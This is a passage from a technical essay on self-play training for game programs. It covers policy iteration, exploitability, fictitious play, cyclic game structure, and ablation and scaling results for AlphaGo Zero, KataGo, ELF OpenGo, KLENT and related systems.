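The third improvement gives perfect play for all six piles. The policy got worse with five stones before it got better, so even in a game this small, exact policy iteration does not improve play in every position at every step. It must still reach perfect play eventually, because once the policy is perfect in all positions at most $k$ moves from the end, their values are exact, and the next improvement makes it perfect in positions $k+1$ moves from the end. With a limit of 722 moves per game, exact policy iteration would solve Go in at most 722 rounds.

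However, the argument requires exact values for every position in every round. Real programs lack these values because their networks make errors, their searches are limited, and they never see most positions. *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) states that the search improves the policy as long as its value estimates are accurate enough.

Becker and Sunberg (2025), in *Simultaneous AlphaZero*, derived a bound that shows how such errors add up. They studied a relative of AlphaZero for games in which both players move at once. If $V_K$ is the learned value function after $K$ rounds and $V^*$ the true one, then under their assumptions, with high probability,

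$$\lVert V_K - V^*\rVert \le \rho^K\,\lVert V_0 - V^*\rVert + \frac{1-\rho^K}{1-\rho}\,(\varepsilon_{\text{search}} + \varepsilon_{\text{fit}}).$$

The double bars stand for an average error over positions, and $\rho$ is a number below 1. The first term, left over from the starting network, shrinks with every round, but the second remains. If $\rho$ is 0.9 and the search and the fitting each add an error of 0.01 per round, the bound levels off at $0.02/0.1 = 0.2$, ten times the error added in a single round.

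Becker and Sunberg proved this for a version of their program that trains on positions drawn from a fixed distribution. They did not prove it for the version that uses self-play, where the positions depend on the player. Their proof also relies on discounting, which makes later rewards count for less, whereas in Go a win after 300 moves counts as much as a win after 100.

Learning values from games that the current policy has played is hard to analyse even with a single decision-maker. Srikant (2023), in *On The Convergence Of Policy Iteration-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describes it as a known open problem and proves that the method converges if the program looks far enough ahead in the improvement step. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (2026) places policy iteration and value iteration at opposite ends of a family of methods. Value iteration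 skips the full evaluation and updates each value from the positions one move later. That work trains programs this way, with no tree search during training.

The problem of unvisited positions also arises in the toy game. Suppose every game starts with six stones, so the second player should win, and a program has learned to take one stone when it moves first. Its copy then takes two, leaving three, and goes on to win. A pile of four never comes up in training, so nothing corrects the program's mistaken plan to take two stones from it.

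An opponent can now move first and take two, leaving four. The program takes two, and the opponent takes the last two and wins. The opponent's first move is no better than the program's usual one, since both lose against perfect play, but the program has never had to answer it. AlphaGo Zero uses random moves and search noise to bring such positions into training, though these can reach only a tiny fraction of the possible positions in Go.

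### Exploitability

To measure a weakness like this, let $u(\sigma,\pi)$ be the average result of strategy $\sigma$ against strategy $\pi$, with a win counting as +1 and a loss as −1. The best response to $\pi$ is the strategy that scores highest against it, and the exploitability of $\pi$ is

$$\operatorname{expl}(\pi) = \max_\sigma u(\sigma,\pi) - v,$$

where $v$ is what the opponent would get if both sides played perfectly. If the players swap sides after each game, $v$ is 0. The toy program loses to its best response from both sides, so its exploitability is 1, the highest possible. Yet in every training game it won as the second player, exactly as perfect play would.

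A perfect player has an exploitability of 0. Two strategies form a Nash equilibrium if neither player can gain by changing only their own strategy. In a two-player zero-sum game, this is true exactly when neither strategy is exploitable.

Nobody can calculate the exploitability of a Go program exactly, because that would require finding the best strategy against it among an enormous number. As Wang and colleagues point out, any opponent that beats the program gives a lower bound. If the opponent wins 90% of games, it averages $0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8$ per game, so the exploitability is at least 0.8. Failing to find such an opponent does not give an upper bound.

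Rock-paper-scissors is small enough for an exact calculation. The players choose at the same time, so they need to be unpredictable, while in Go perfect play requires no randomness. Consider a player who chooses rock half the time, paper 30% of the time and scissors 20%. The average results against this player are:

- always rock: $0.2 - 0.3 = -0.1$
- always paper: $0.5 - 0.2 = 0.3$
- always scissors: $0.3 - 0.5 = -0.2$

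The value of the game is 0, so the mixture's exploitability is 0.3. The player breaks even against a copy of itself, so one could never detect the problem from self-play results alone. Only the mixture of one third each has an exploitability of 0.

### Fictitious play

In the simplest form of self-play, each new player is a best response to the previous one. In rock-paper-scissors, this produces an endless cycle from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. Every player in the cycle has an exploitability of 1, but a record of wins against the previous version would look like steady progress, because each new player always beats the one before it.

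George Brown proposed an alternative called fictitious play in 1951. Each new player is a best response to the average of all earlier ones instead of just the latest. Starting with rock, and repeating the last choice when two are equally good, the process runs like this:

| Rounds | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Exploitability of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 0.30 |
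| 19 | 10 | 3 | 6 | 0.21 |
| 31 | 10 | 15 | 6 | 0.16 |
| 46 | 10 | 15 | 21 | 0.13 |
| 9,964 | 3,403 | 3,240 | 3,321 | 0.008 |

The choices still cycle, but each run of the same choice lasts three rounds longer than the last, and the average frequency of each choice slowly approaches one third. The most recent player is still as exploitable as before, because it always makes the same choice.

In fictitious play, each player chooses an exact best response to the opponent's whole history in every round. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that in any two-player zero-sum game with a finite number of strategies, the players' average strategies then approach equilibrium, in the sense that their exploitability tends to 0. The theorem does not guarantee this for the latest version of each player.

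Go has a finite number of strategies if games have a maximum length, so the theorem covers it in principle, but AlphaGo Zero did not meet the theorem's conditions. Its opponent was the best network so far, and it improved on that network only approximately. Its training data mixed games from several rounds, but the program never played against an average of all its earlier versions, and DeepMind did not use such an average as the final player. Wang and colleagues mention the convergence of idealised self-play as one reason to hope that a program trained this way would be hard to exploit. The theorem justifies that hope for actual Go programs only to the extent that their training resembles fictitious play.

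### Transitive and cyclic parts of a game

Ordinary self-play would still work if beating the latest version always meant beating the earlier ones too. In *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) at DeepMind examined when this holds. They write $\phi(v,w)$ for the advantage of player $v$ over player $w$, for instance the probability that $v$ wins minus one half, and prove that it always splits into two parts:

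$$\phi(v,w) = \underbrace{f(v) - f(w)}_{\text{transitive}} + \underbrace{c(v,w)}_{\text{cyclic}}.$$

The first part is the difference between two players' ratings. In the second, each player's advantages and disadvantages cancel out over the whole population. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) gives the rating $f(v)$ as the average advantage of $v$ over a population in which every player has equal weight. It also proves that this split is unique.

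Take three invented players. A beats B in 90% of games, B beats C in 90%, and C beats A in 60%. The advantages are $\phi(A,B)=0.4$, $\phi(B,C)=0.4$ and $\phi(A,C)=-0.1$. Averaging over all three players, including a 0 for each player against itself, gives

$$f(A) = \frac{0 + 0.4 - 0.1}{3} = 0.1, \qquad f(B) = 0, \qquad f(C) = -0.1 .$$

The ratings alone predict that A beats C 70% of the time, but the true figure is 40%. The cyclic part accounts for the difference. It adds 30 percentage points to A's chance of beating B, to B's chance of beating C, and to C's chance of beating A.

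In a purely transitive game, training against any opponent leads to the same best player. Balduzzi and colleagues consider self-play well suited to games that follow the Elo formula, because the opponent is never too weak to learn from. In a purely cyclic game, a player can improve against some opponents only by getting worse against others. Balduzzi and colleagues tested self-play on Colonel Blotto, a game of dividing limited forces between battlefields, and on a variant of it. Both games are highly cyclic, and self-play did far worse than methods that train a population of players.

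Few games are purely transitive or purely cyclic. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) likewise places real games on a spectrum between the two. If the cyclic part of Go is small, each version of a very strong program that beats its predecessor should also beat the earlier versions. If it is large, a version can beat its predecessor and still do worse against other players. The smooth rise in AlphaGo Zero's rating fits a small cyclic part.

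But the size of the cyclic part depends on which players are in the population. With only A and B, the ratings become 0.2 and −0.2, and their difference explains the 90% result exactly, so there is no cyclic part until C joins. Balduzzi and colleagues give the example of rock-paper-scissors, where someone who has seen only rock and paper would conclude that paper is simply better. A rating curve based on related Go programs could fail to show a cycle for the same reason.

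### Whether cycles disappear as skill rises

Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, also at DeepMind, proposed in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020) that the games people enjoy playing have a shape like a spinning top. Height represents skill, and width represents the amount of non-transitivity. The shape is widest in the middle, where many styles of play beat one another in cycles. It narrows towards the strongest players and towards the weakest, who lose to almost everyone.

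Czarnecki and colleagues proved that the cycles in Go can be enormous. Their proof uses players who send messages through their moves. Each player has 180 points on its own half of the board, and the order in which it fills them can encode about 1,000 bits, enough to identify one of $2^{1000}$ players. Once both have identified themselves, they look up who is meant to win, and the other resigns. The lookup table can contain any results, so Go has a cycle of at least $2^{1000}$ strategies. These strategies are bizarre and weak, and the proof doesn't cover cycles among strong players. The claim that cycles shrink among the strongest players is a hypothesis, which Czarnecki and colleagues tested by experiment.

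"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" studied several real games, using about 1,000 players for each. The players were standard search programs with different search depths and random seeds, and some tried to lose. All the players played each other, and those in a Nash equilibrium of the results formed the first group. Removing them and repeating the calculation on the rest gave each later group. A large group means that many players of similar strength beat each other in cycles, as in rock-paper-scissors. The groups were largest at medium strength and smaller among the weakest and strongest players, although even the strongest players in Go did not form a simple ranking.

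The Go board in this experiment was 3 by 3, and nobody had trained any of the players to exploit a particular opponent. *JiangJun* (2023) analysed more than 10,000 online games of xiangqi (Chinese chess) and also found the most non-transitivity at middle ratings. This evidence has a similar limit, because people who play for a rating have little reason to look for a style that beats one strong player and loses to everybody else.

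Czarnecki and colleagues used the spinning top to explain why simple self-play can succeed. In an idealised version, the players form layers. Everyone in a higher layer beats everyone in a lower one, and cycles exist only within a layer. If a training population contains a whole layer, any new player that beats the entire population must come from a higher layer. Narrow layers need only a small population, and if each layer has a single member, self-play is enough because it is training with a population of one. The researchers suggest that tree search and a suitable network start a program high on the spinning top, where few cycles remain.

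They also simulated this kind of training with the players they had sampled. They started with a population of the weakest players and repeatedly replaced its oldest member with the weakest player that beat the population on average. Small populations kept cycling, while in almost all the real games those above a critical size reached the strongest players. The test was deliberately pessimistic, so it doesn't show that AlphaGo Zero needed a population. DeepMind and others later trained against populations in games where self-play worked poorly.

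In the idealised version, a Go program near the top should lose only to players of about its own strength or better. Czarnecki and colleagues proved a looser version for groups of players, in which a stronger group, using the right mixture of its members, does at least as well as a weaker group. One member of the stronger group can still lose to a member of the weaker one. A Go program is a single player, so the theorem doesn't rule out a loss to a weak opponent with the right style.

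Wang and colleagues took the spinning-top claim to imply that results involving very strong programs should be mostly transitive, and they tested this by training opponents specifically to beat KataGo.

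## Tests of what the strength depends on

Researchers can test how much a component contributed to AlphaGo Zero's strength by removing or changing it and retraining the program, which is called an ablation. DeepMind ran a few ablations in 2017. Most of the others come from outside teams that rebuilt the program, usually with much less hardware.

### Human games or self-play games

Silver and colleagues trained a second network with the same design as AlphaGo Zero's to predict expert moves in games from KGS, an online Go server. It was a strong baseline, predicting those moves at least as well as any earlier program. They then compared the two networks on professional games from a separate collection, and had each one play games by guiding a search.

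The human-trained network played better at first, and it was better at predicting professionals' moves and who won their games. But AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of training.

A network can therefore play better Go while being worse at predicting what professionals do. Suppose White can win a position, but only through a sequence that few people would find. Professionals will usually lose it as White, so a network trained on their games learns to rate it as bad for White. That rating predicts human results accurately, but it undervalues the position for a player who can find the sequence.

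The comparison between AlphaGo Zero and the network trained on human games from the KGS server changed more than the source of the games. AlphaGo Zero's games improved as it trained, while the KGS games stayed the same. AlphaGo Zero also learned from the share of search visits each move received, while the human-trained network learned from the one move a human played in each position, even when that move was a mistake. The test therefore shows that the whole self-play procedure beat imitation. It doesn't show that starting from human games is harmful, because the human-trained network never went on to train by self-play.

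Silver and colleagues concluded that learning without human data takes only a few hours longer than imitating human games and reaches a much higher level. But self-play used a large, undisclosed number of machines during those hours, and imitation doesn't need any self-play games.

### The same games, different networks

Silver and colleagues at DeepMind also ran the opposite test, training four different networks on the same fixed set of games, which AlphaGo Zero had played after 72 hours of training. AlphaGo Lee had used plain convolutional layers, which combine each point of the board with its neighbours, and separate networks for policy and value. AlphaGo Zero used residual blocks and a single network with both outputs. The four networks covered every combination of these choices, and each then played using AlphaGo Zero's search with five seconds per move.

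Residual blocks added over 600 Elo points, and merging the separate networks for predicting moves and results added about 600 more. The merged network predicted moves slightly less accurately but results more accurately. It also needed less computation, so it could search more in five seconds, but Silver and colleagues thought the main benefit was that learning both tasks together gave the network a more useful internal description of the position.

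A gap of 1,200 points means the stronger player is expected to score 99.9%, and this gap was between networks that had learned from the same games. Good self-play data alone clearly didn't guarantee a strong player. In a full training run, the gap might have been even larger, because a weaker network would also have produced weaker games to learn from.

### Search during play

The 40-day version of AlphaGo Zero was rated 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it. Under the Elo formula, this 2,130-point gap means the network alone would score about one point in 210,000 games against the full program. No match could confirm that figure directly, so it depends on a series of results against players with ratings in between.

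Without search, the network was still only 89 rating points below AlphaGo Fan, which searched on 176 GPUs and had beaten the European champion. But the network had spent 40 days learning from the results of searches, so the rating gap between playing with and without search measures only what search added during play, not how strong the network would have become if it had trained without search.

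Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019) replicated AlphaZero at Facebook in *ELF OpenGo*. They found that even with their final network, doubling the number of search visits per move added about 200 Elo points. They took this as a sign that the network was too small to learn everything the search could find. The same gain would also occur if some Go positions have to be calculated move by move.

### Training without search

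*Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Ota, Osa and colleagues, 2026) tested what researchers had mostly assumed for years, that self-play in board games is too unstable without search to guide it. The test used a program called KLENT, which does no look-ahead during training.

In AlphaZero, the network estimates the value of a position, and the search works out the value of each move. KLENT's network estimates the value $Q(s,a)$ of every move directly. The program then picks the new policy $\pi'$ that maximises

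$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi'}\big[Q(s,a)\big] - \beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi'\,\Vert\,\pi) + \alpha\,H(\pi').$$

The first term favours moves with high estimated values. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new policy has moved from the old policy $\pi$ and penalises large changes. The third is the entropy, which is higher when the probabilities are spread over many moves. The best policy has an exact formula:

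$$\pi'(a\mid s) = \frac{1}{Z(s)}\exp\!\left(\frac{Q(s,a)+\beta\log\pi(a\mid s)}{\alpha+\beta}\right),$$

where $Z(s)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. The program plays by $\pi'$ and trains its policy output to match it.

The two methods give similar training targets in the invented position used earlier to explain AlphaGo Zero's search. Moves A, B and C had policy probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the search found average values of 0.06, 0.20 and 0.16. After 100 visits, the training target was 0.30, 0.60 and 0.10. From the same probabilities and values, KLENT's formula gives 0.31, 0.53 and 0.17 with the settings Ota and colleagues used ($\alpha = 0.03$, $\beta = 0.1$). The formula needs no visits, but its values have to come from the network instead of a search, so they may be badly wrong early in training.

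KLENT trains its value estimates on a mixture of the game's final result and its own later estimates, weighted by a parameter $\lambda$ like the one in TD-Gammon. In trials on 9×9 Go, a mixture gave a smaller total error than the final result alone, which is unbiased but very noisy.

The two penalties keep self-play from going round in circles. Ota and colleagues showed this on matching pennies, in which two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match and the other if they differ. For games in which both players choose once and at the same time, they proved that the policies settle down, at least from a starting point close enough to the solution, if

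$$\alpha(\alpha+2\beta) > \tfrac14\lVert R\rVert^2 ,$$

where $R$ is the table of results and $\lVert R\rVert$ measures its size. For matching pennies, the right-hand side is 1. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 1$ the left-hand side is 1.25, and the policies converged. With $\alpha = 0.3$ it is 0.69, and they kept cycling, much as best responses do in rock-paper-scissors. Something similar happened in a real game. When the researchers removed the entropy term, the win rate in Animal Shogi, a tiny version of shogi, climbed to 75% and then fell.

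They compared KLENT with several other methods on five games, using networks of the same design. They measured computation by counting how often a program applied the rules of the game to get a new position, which a search does many times per move. Playing without search against fixed, previously trained opponents, KLENT reached an average win rate of 50% after 75 million such steps. The best of the other methods, a version of AlphaZero called Gumbel AlphaZero that works with fewer visits, needed 300 million.

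The researchers also gave every player a search of 800 visits per move, after 800 million training steps each. These are the win rates against the fixed opponents:

| Game | AlphaZero | Gumbel AlphaZero | KLENT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal Shogi | 31% | 67% | 63% |
| Gardner Chess (5×5 board) | 64% | 70% | 81% |
| 9×9 Go | 7% | 37% | 89% |
| Hex | 8% | 47% | 98% |
| Othello | 51% | 47% | 55% |

A program that never searched in training can therefore still make good use of search afterwards. Ota and colleagues suggest that skipping search in training helps most in games with many legal moves. The results for 9×9 Go and Hex, which average 42 and 91 legal moves, fit that explanation, as do those for Animal Shogi and Gardner Chess, which average fewer than 10. Othello doesn't fit as well, because KLENT still learned clearly faster there even though the game averages only about 8 legal moves.

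These results come from training with limited computing power. AlphaZero's training had been stopped early when it scored 7% in 9×9 Go, and Ota and colleagues say that search may still do better when thousands of GPUs are available. KLENT learned much more efficiently than AlphaZero on smaller boards, but only about as efficiently on the full 19×19 board. Self-play can therefore work without search during training, at least in games of moderate size.

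### Where KataGo saved computation

The most detailed ablations come from KataGo. In *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, Wu (2019) kept AlphaZero's basic loop, starting from random play, and looked for ways to reduce the compute it needed. KataGo's main run took 19 days on at most 28 GPUs and produced 4.2 million games. It used about 1.4 GPU-years, compared with 74 for ELF OpenGo, and KataGo won 239 of 400 games against ELF OpenGo at 1,600 visits per move. Wu puts DeepMind's main Go run with AlphaZero at 41 TPU-years.

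He then repeated the first two days of training several times, leaving out one component each time. The last column shows how many times longer training took to reach the same rating without the component:

| Component left out | Elo points lost after two days | Extra training time |
|---|---|---|
| Varied search budgets | 87 | 1.37× |
| Forced visits and cleaned-up policy targets | 53 | 1.25× |
| Global pooling | 176 | 1.60× |
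| Predicting the opponent's reply | 74 | 1.30× |
| Predicting ownership and score | 190 | 1.65× |
| Hand-made Go features | 161 | 1.55× |

The varied search budgets address a conflict in AlphaZero's training. The value output gets only one result per game, so it benefits from many quick games. The policy output gets a target for every move, but if the search is short, the target hardly differs from what the network already predicted. KataGo searched thoroughly on a random quarter of its moves and quickly on the rest, and trained only on positions with a thorough search. At first the two budgets were 600 and 100 visits, an average of 225 per move, which allowed about 2.7 times as many games as 600 visits throughout. The mixture beat all five fixed budgets that Wu tried between 100 and 600.

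Forced visits address a problem with AlphaGo Zero's search noise. A good but unfamiliar move may look bad after one visit, so the search drops it. KataGo guarantees such moves a minimum number of visits. Most of them are bad, however, so KataGo subtracts the forced visits before training unless the move has proved good.

Convolutional layers pass information only between neighbouring points, so KataGo's network also uses global pooling. It calculates averages and maximums over the whole board and feeds them into the local calculations. Ko fights require this whole-board information because a player who can't immediately retake a stone plays a threat elsewhere, possibly on the far side of the board.

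Training KataGo to predict which player will own each point at the end of the game helped most. KataGo also predicts the winning margin. If it loses because it misjudged one corner, these predictions let training correct mainly its judgment of that corner, which the win-or-loss result alone wouldn't identify. Wu found that this still helped when the program was playing at about the level of human professionals.

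The hand-made features give the network facts it would otherwise have to work out. Examples are how many liberties a chain has, which areas no opponent could take, and which stones the opponent can capture in a ladder (a long forced chase across the board).

Multiplying all six factors gives a total saving of about 9.1 times. The four components that would make sense in other games account for a factor of 3.6, and the two that depend on Go account for 2.6. The multiplication assumes that the savings are independent, which Wu didn't test because each run left out only one component. He suspects that 9.1 is too low, since several components were still becoming more useful when the short runs ended. The overall saving was 50 times, about 5 times what the ablations account for, and he attributes some of this gap to differences in infrastructure and implementation.

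All the reduced versions of KataGo still learned to play well. The ablations measured only how fast they learned over two days, so their eventual strength is unknown. It is therefore safer to credit the removed components with saving computation than with making superhuman play possible.

KataGo also changed the goal slightly, adding score maximisation as a secondary objective, and kept that goal fixed throughout training. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, a blog post from Jane Street, the trading firm where Wu works, reports that the program learned faster with this addition, at least as far as the developers had tested. Handicap games show why it might help. A program trained only to win has little basis for choosing between moves when it rates them all as losing, but a program also trained to maximise its score can still choose the move that should gain more points. KataGo could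 play reasonably in such games without special methods.

### ELF OpenGo's uneven progress

ELF OpenGo tested whether a different team could reproduce AlphaZero's success on different hardware. The main training run used 2,000 GPUs for about 16 days and produced 20 million games. Tian and colleagues judged the program superhuman after nine days by comparing it with an earlier prototype, which had won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals. In those games, the prototype had about 50 seconds per move, or 80,000 visits, and the humans had no time limit. Nobody can reproduce the prototype because its developers changed the code while it was training, but the final program was about 150 Elo points stronger.

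Training was less smooth than DeepMind's reports suggest. The program's strength varied a lot between saved versions, even when the researchers made the training steps smaller. Ratings that compare each version only with the one before it can hide such setbacks, just as they would hide the cycle in rock-paper-scissors. Comparing versions more often inflates these ratings further.

Tian and colleagues also used Nash averaging, which rates each version by its results against an equilibrium mixture of all the saved versions. By this measure, the program got worse between 300,000 and 400,000 training steps, a decline that did not appear in the ordinary self-play rating. ELF OpenGo mostly copied AlphaZero, which had dropped AlphaGo Zero's test for new networks. The lack of this test may be one reason why ELF OpenGo's progress was less steady.

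Early in training, the program also overrated White's chances, so it resigned too soon when playing Black, and the stored games became less varied. Without a correction, training on these games could have made the bias worse. ELF OpenGo corrected it by drawing equal numbers of Black wins and White wins for training.

Ladders remained a weakness. In a ladder, one player attacks a chain that has a single liberty left. Each time the defender extends the chain to gain a second liberty, the attacker takes one away, and the chase runs diagonally across the board. If the chain reaches the edge, it is captured. If it reaches another of the defender's stones, it usually escapes, often leaving the attacker with a badly damaged position. Beginners learn ladders early because the moves are forced and easy to follow. But a program has to look dozens of moves ahead to see the outcome, and one stone in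 the opposite corner can reverse it.

ELF OpenGo learned ladders slowly and never fully mastered them. AlphaGo Zero also learned them surprisingly late. In some games between ELF OpenGo's prototype and professionals, the prototype's estimated chance of winning dropped suddenly. Tian and colleagues attribute these drops to weaknesses that the professionals exploited, such as its handling of ladders. The professionals gained an advantage but couldn't hold it. Wu had ordinary code detect ladders and pass the result to KataGo's network.

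Tian and colleagues also checked whether ELF OpenGo learned the end of the game first, a pattern Ota and colleagues observed in a toy game with seven positions. But its middle-game and endgame moves improved at nearly the same rate. If knowledge does spread backwards from the end of the game in Go, it spreads too quickly, or with too much overlap, to show up as separate stages.

### Trading training for search

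To see how strength depends on computation, researchers need to train many programs, which is affordable only for small games. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, used Hex, in which two players take turns placing stones and each tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. For AlphaZero agents in Hex, the Elo rating $r$ rises with the logarithm of the training computation $C$:

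$$r = a + b\log_{10} C .$$

The slope $b$ is the same for every board size Jones tested, so results on small boards predict how much computation a larger board will need. Strength rose smoothly, without the sudden jump he had thought possible. He added that this smoothness might be peculiar to Hex and its simple rules.

Jones suggested a simple picture that would produce such a law. Imagine that each agent has a pool of strategies in proportion to its computation, and whoever has the better strategy wins. If all the strategies come from the same source, the best one overall is equally likely to be any of them, so agent A beats agent B with probability

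$$\frac{C_A}{C_A+C_B}.$$

An agent with twice the computation would win two games out of three. Under the Elo formula, the difference in ratings is then $r_A - r_B = 400\log_{10}(C_A/C_B)$, or about 120 points for each doubling of computation and 400 for each factor of ten. This model doesn't describe the strategies, but it shows how an intricate game could follow a simple law.

Computation can also go into search during play. Jones found a simple rule for trading training against search, so an agent with less training could make up for it by searching more. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022), which reuses some of his data, notes that the training searches always used 64 visits, so differences along the curve in that data come entirely from search during play. The trade-off surprised Jones because search during play seemed to need so much less computation than training. His explanation was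 that a search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve the network for all positions that might arise.

In Hex, many combinations of training and search can produce the same rating, which makes it harder to attribute strength to either one. AlphaGo Zero's 2,130-point gap is therefore specific to one network and one amount of thinking time.

### Power laws and larger networks

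Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, found a similar pattern for AlphaZero agents in Connect Four and in Pentago, a five-in-a-row game in which players also rotate parts of the board. They pointed out that this pattern is equivalent to a power law. If each player has a strength $\gamma = 10^{r/400}$, the Elo formula becomes $\gamma_A/(\gamma_A+\gamma_B)$, and a rating that grows with $\log C$ means $\gamma$ grows as a power of $C$. In Jones's picture of strategy pools, the power would be exactly 1.

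Strength also followed a power law in the size of the network. Together, the two laws give the best size for a given training budget, and the result is a large network that stops training long before it has finished improving. The rating curves of AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero instead have long tails with little progress, and both networks were much smaller than the optimum that Neumann and Gros calculated. If the law held for Go, chess and shogi, networks up to 100 times larger would have reached higher ratings in the same training time.

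That is a large extrapolation from Connect Four, and Neumann and Gros warn that the games and networks differ. Larger networks also take longer to evaluate each position, so they can search fewer positions in a match with a time limit. One possible compromise is to enlarge the network during training, as KataGo did. It started with 6 residual blocks and grew to 20, so it used little computation on a large network while its games were still poor.

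Their later paper, *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024), examines why strength should follow a power law and connects this to how often positions occur in self-play. Under Zipf's law, best known from word counts, the frequency of the $n$-th most common item is roughly proportional to $1/n$, or to some other power of $n$.

A simplified game shows how self-play can produce this pattern. Suppose every turn offers ten equally likely moves, and different sequences of moves always lead to different positions. Each position after $k$ moves then occurs in one game out of $10^k$. There are $10^k$ positions at that depth, so if all positions are ranked from most to least common, these have ranks of around $10^k$. Frequency is therefore roughly 1 divided by rank. A program that learns common positions first soon runs out of them, and each further gain requires learning many more positions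 that it sees much less often. These diminishing returns are one way a power law could arise.

### A rebuild in 2026

The most recent evidence on cost comes from Eric Jang, who rebuilt AlphaGo for what he estimates was a few thousand dollars of rented computing. In the longer transcript of his Dwarkesh Podcast interview, he says he wanted to know whether six years of hardware progress had made KataGo's tricks unnecessary. He reports that he could drop some, but that others remained very useful.

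*AutoGo*, the page that accompanies Jang's code, reports that his best model wins 77% of its games against a recent KataGo release, a lead of about 210 Elo points. The page's system diagram shows four workstation GPUs, and a computing company donated credits for the project. Claude, Anthropic's language model, ran the experiments under Jang's direction.

The page omits the number of visits each side used and whether the winning model started from random weights, so the 77% can't be compared directly with Wu's results. Jang's project is not an ablation, because the hardware, the software and the programmer's tools had all changed since 2017, and the low price reflects all these changes together.

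### How much was built in

Silver and colleagues described AlphaGo Zero as learning "tabula rasa", from a blank slate. In 2018 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that AlphaZero's tree search and the board structure built into its network were a form of innate knowledge that its designers had supplied.

He was clearly right that the designers supplied them, and search in particular made play much stronger. But KLENT weakens the idea that self-play needs search built into training to succeed. Its designers replaced the search with a general formula for updating a policy. They had to supply that formula too, but it contains nothing about looking ahead in a game.

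There is less evidence on whether self-play needs a network with the board's grid built in. DeepMind's comparison of four networks doesn't test this, because all four used convolutional layers and the 1,200-point gap came from other design choices. Neumann and Gros used networks without a built-in grid for Connect Four and Pentago, so their agents had to learn from their games which points lie next to each other. The agents improved steadily, but both games are much smaller than Go. For the full-size board, DeepMind, Facebook, Wu, and Ota and colleagues all used convolutional networks, so their results don't show how well self-play would work there without one.

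KataGo's global pooling complicates Marcus's argument because it shows that the network's built-in structure restricted learning as well as helping it. Convolution builds in the assumption that what matters in Go is mostly local. Wu made learning 1.6 times faster by adding global pooling, which lets the network use information from the whole board.

Marcus's objection also covers two different kinds of knowledge. One is knowledge of what sort of problem Go is, which is reflected in the choice of a grid-shaped network and a search procedure. The other is knowledge of how to play well, such as knowing that a certain corner sequence is good or that a group with two eyes is alive. AlphaZero's designers supplied a lot of the first kind and almost none of the second. When Wu added some of the second kind, such as the status of ladders, it cut training time by about a third in his two-day runs.

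## Experiments that change the opponents or the starting positions

KataGo and KLENT introduced changes to the network, the search or the training targets, but both programs still learned by playing themselves. Other researchers have chosen different opponents or started games from positions other than the opening. The rules and the win condition stay the same, so these experiments test the self-generated curriculum more directly.

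### Choosing opponents from the past

In current-policy self-play, the latest version of the network plays every side. Its opponent is always equally strong, but the network can forget how to handle a style it no longer plays. Checkpoint self-play guards against this by using copies of the network saved during training, called checkpoints, as opponents.

If all the copies are equally likely opponents, the program wastes many games on early versions that it easily beats. A weighted choice avoids this. Let $x$ be the learner's win rate against a saved version. Two possible weights for that version are

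$$(1-x)^p \qquad\text{and}\qquad x(1-x).$$

The table shows how each rule would divide the games among four invented versions, with $p = 2$:

| Saved version | Learner's win rate | Share under $(1-x)^2$ | Share under $x(1-x)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 0.3% | 8% |
| B | 80% | 4% | 26% |
| C | 50% | 27% | 40% |
| D | 20% | 69% | 26% |

The first rule gives more weight to opponents that often beat the learner, and a larger $p$ strengthens this emphasis. The second gives the most weight to evenly matched opponents because $x(1-x)$ is the variance of the result, which is largest at one half. This is also why an equal opponent teaches well. An opponent that the learner never beats gets the highest possible weight under the first rule and none under the second.

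### AlphaStar's league

DeepMind used both rules for AlphaStar, a program for the video game StarCraft II, in which players build armies in real time and see only the parts of the map near their own units. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues described it in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2019). AlphaStar first learned to imitate human games and then trained in a "league" of three kinds of players:

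- Main agents played against themselves and against past members of the league, with more games against those that beat them.
- Main exploiters trained only to beat the main agents. When they were losing too often to learn much, they used the $x(1-x)$ rule to pick easier past versions.
- League exploiters looked for weaknesses shared by the whole league.

The exploiters did not have to be good all-round players. If an exploiter found a strategy that beat the main agents, a copy of that exploiter joined the league, and the main agents had to learn to counter the strategy.

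In DeepMind's ablations, players trained by plain self-play reached a high Elo rating but forgot more, doing worse against some of their own earlier versions than players that also trained against past versions. A rating could therefore rise while weaknesses remained, as the theory of cyclic games predicts. Adding exploiters to the league made the main agents stronger still. Every player in these tests had first learned from human games, so the ablations don't show how well a league would do starting from random play.

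### A small test in a card game

An experiment in Big 2, a card game for four players, came out the other way. Each player gets 13 cards, and the first to play them all wins. Patwa (2026), in *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2*, trained programs on 320,000 games each, using a laptop. In the tests, the program played 1,000 games against three copies of a scripted player, so winning 25% would be an average result. These are the win rates for PPO, a standard method that makes moves more likely if they turn out better than expected:

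| Opponents in training | Against Random | Against Greedy | Against Smart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current policy | 90.1% | 64.8% | 43.5% |
| Saved checkpoints | 88.7% | 61.6% | 40.6% |
| Smart only | 83.9% | 55.4% | 37.8% |

Random picks any legal play, and Greedy picks the weakest one that isn't a pass. Smart, the strongest of the three, tries to save its twos (the highest cards) and keep useful combinations together.

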